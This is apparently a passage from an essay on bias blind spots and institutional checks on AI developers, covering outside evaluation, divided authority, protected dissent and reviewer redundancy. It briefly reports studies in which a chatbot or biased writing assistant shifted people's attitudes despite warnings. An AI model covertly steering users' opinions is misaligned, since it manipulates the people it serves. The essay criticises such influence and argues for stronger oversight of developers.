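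The third study addressed people's belief that they were immune to deceptive advertisements. The researchers simply told some participants that they were vulnerable. They showed others by asking them to judge an advertisement, then pointing out that if they had found it convincing and missed the fake expert, it had fooled them. The participants who had seen their own vulnerability resisted deceptive advertisements best. Sagarin and colleagues concluded that people need to believe both that someone is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that the attempt could work on them.

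The method works only when someone can prove the mistake. This is easy with a fake expert, but much harder with a political opinion that a chatbot has shifted by a few points. Developers could probably use the method with the staff who approve access to restricted models. They could add invented applicants with forged credentials to the queue, then show each reviewer which ones she had approved.

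Another approach is to teach people why they can't see their own biases. In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler confirmed that people rely more on introspection than on behaviour when judging their own bias, but not when judging other people's, and found that people think this is the right way to judge.

According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of study notes, Pronin and Kugler also had some students read an article on how much of our behaviour is automatic, and these students showed no bias blind spot. This fits with Wilson and Dunn's review *Self-Knowledge*, which explains that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including processes involved in attitudes and self-esteem. Students who learn this have a reason to stop assuming they were fair just because they noticed no bias in themselves.

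The result is encouraging, but it concerns how people rated themselves. A person can admit that she is as biased as everybody else and still make the same biased decisions. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warnings and explanations didn't stop a biased writing assistant from shifting people's attitudes. This suggests that humility alone doesn't protect people from influence, though the experiments measured something different and so aren't a failed replication.

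### Checks that work on overconfident people

Institutional checks can work even if the person being checked remains as sure of herself as ever. Personal training is cheaper, and it can reach small decisions that no one will ever review. But someone who trusts a developer because its staff have taken a course on bias is again relying on what happens inside the staff's heads.

Outside evaluation is the most direct check. In METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, outsiders found gaps and the developer then acted on what they found. Publishing evidence also lets people the developer didn't choose look for mistakes, though it can help attackers or reveal trade secrets. A developer can publish less and still allow a real check if it shows the full evidence to evaluators who are free to publish their conclusions without its approval.

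When authority is divided, no one both makes a rule and decides whether they have followed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June executive order because the director of the NSA both sets the standard for which models need special treatment and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts in a position to catch errors. The article also objects that the order gives no explicit public criteria for trusted partners.

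It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. It also calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for partners, based on what those partners do. The research centres don't depend on money from developers, so they have no stake in whether a given model needs special treatment. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The proposal would make the assessors more independent of companies than of the government, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

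Protecting dissent matters because employees often know things that outsiders don't think to ask about. A comment on the repost of *Why Does Power Corrupt?* describes rulers who pursue bad ideas because their yes-men tell them the ideas are good, and praises the official opposition as a remedy. A parliamentary opposition can attack a government's plan without being disloyal to the country. A developer could similarly appoint people to argue against each major release and let them take their concerns to an outside body. Otherwise, its leaders may mistake employees' silence for agreement.

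### Checking the checkers

All these checks have drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an assessor between developers and agencies would add time and expense, but thinks both manageable because the research centres already have the staff, contracts and secure facilities. Reviews can also delay a model that defenders need, and each added reviewer could leak information. A developer may become less careful if it expects a reviewer to catch its mistakes.

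The checkers are people too, and they probably overrate their own fairness as much as anyone else does. But an evaluator who overrates herself doesn't necessarily overrate the company she is evaluating, so each checker doesn't need another checker in an endless chain. The bias blind spot makes people quick to see bias in others, which is useful in an inspection. The evaluator becomes less useful if she starts to think of the company as "us", for instance because it pays her, chooses what she sees or might hire her next year.

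Each further check also catches fewer flaws than the one before. If a developer misses 20% of serious flaws and each reviewer independently misses 20% of those that remain, 4% get past one reviewer, 0.8% get past two and 0.16% get past three. At some point another reviewer would catch too few flaws to justify adding her. As with developers voting on a release, shared mistakes weaken the check. If all three reviewers trained at the same laboratories, it would be better to replace one of them with somebody from elsewhere than to add a fourth.
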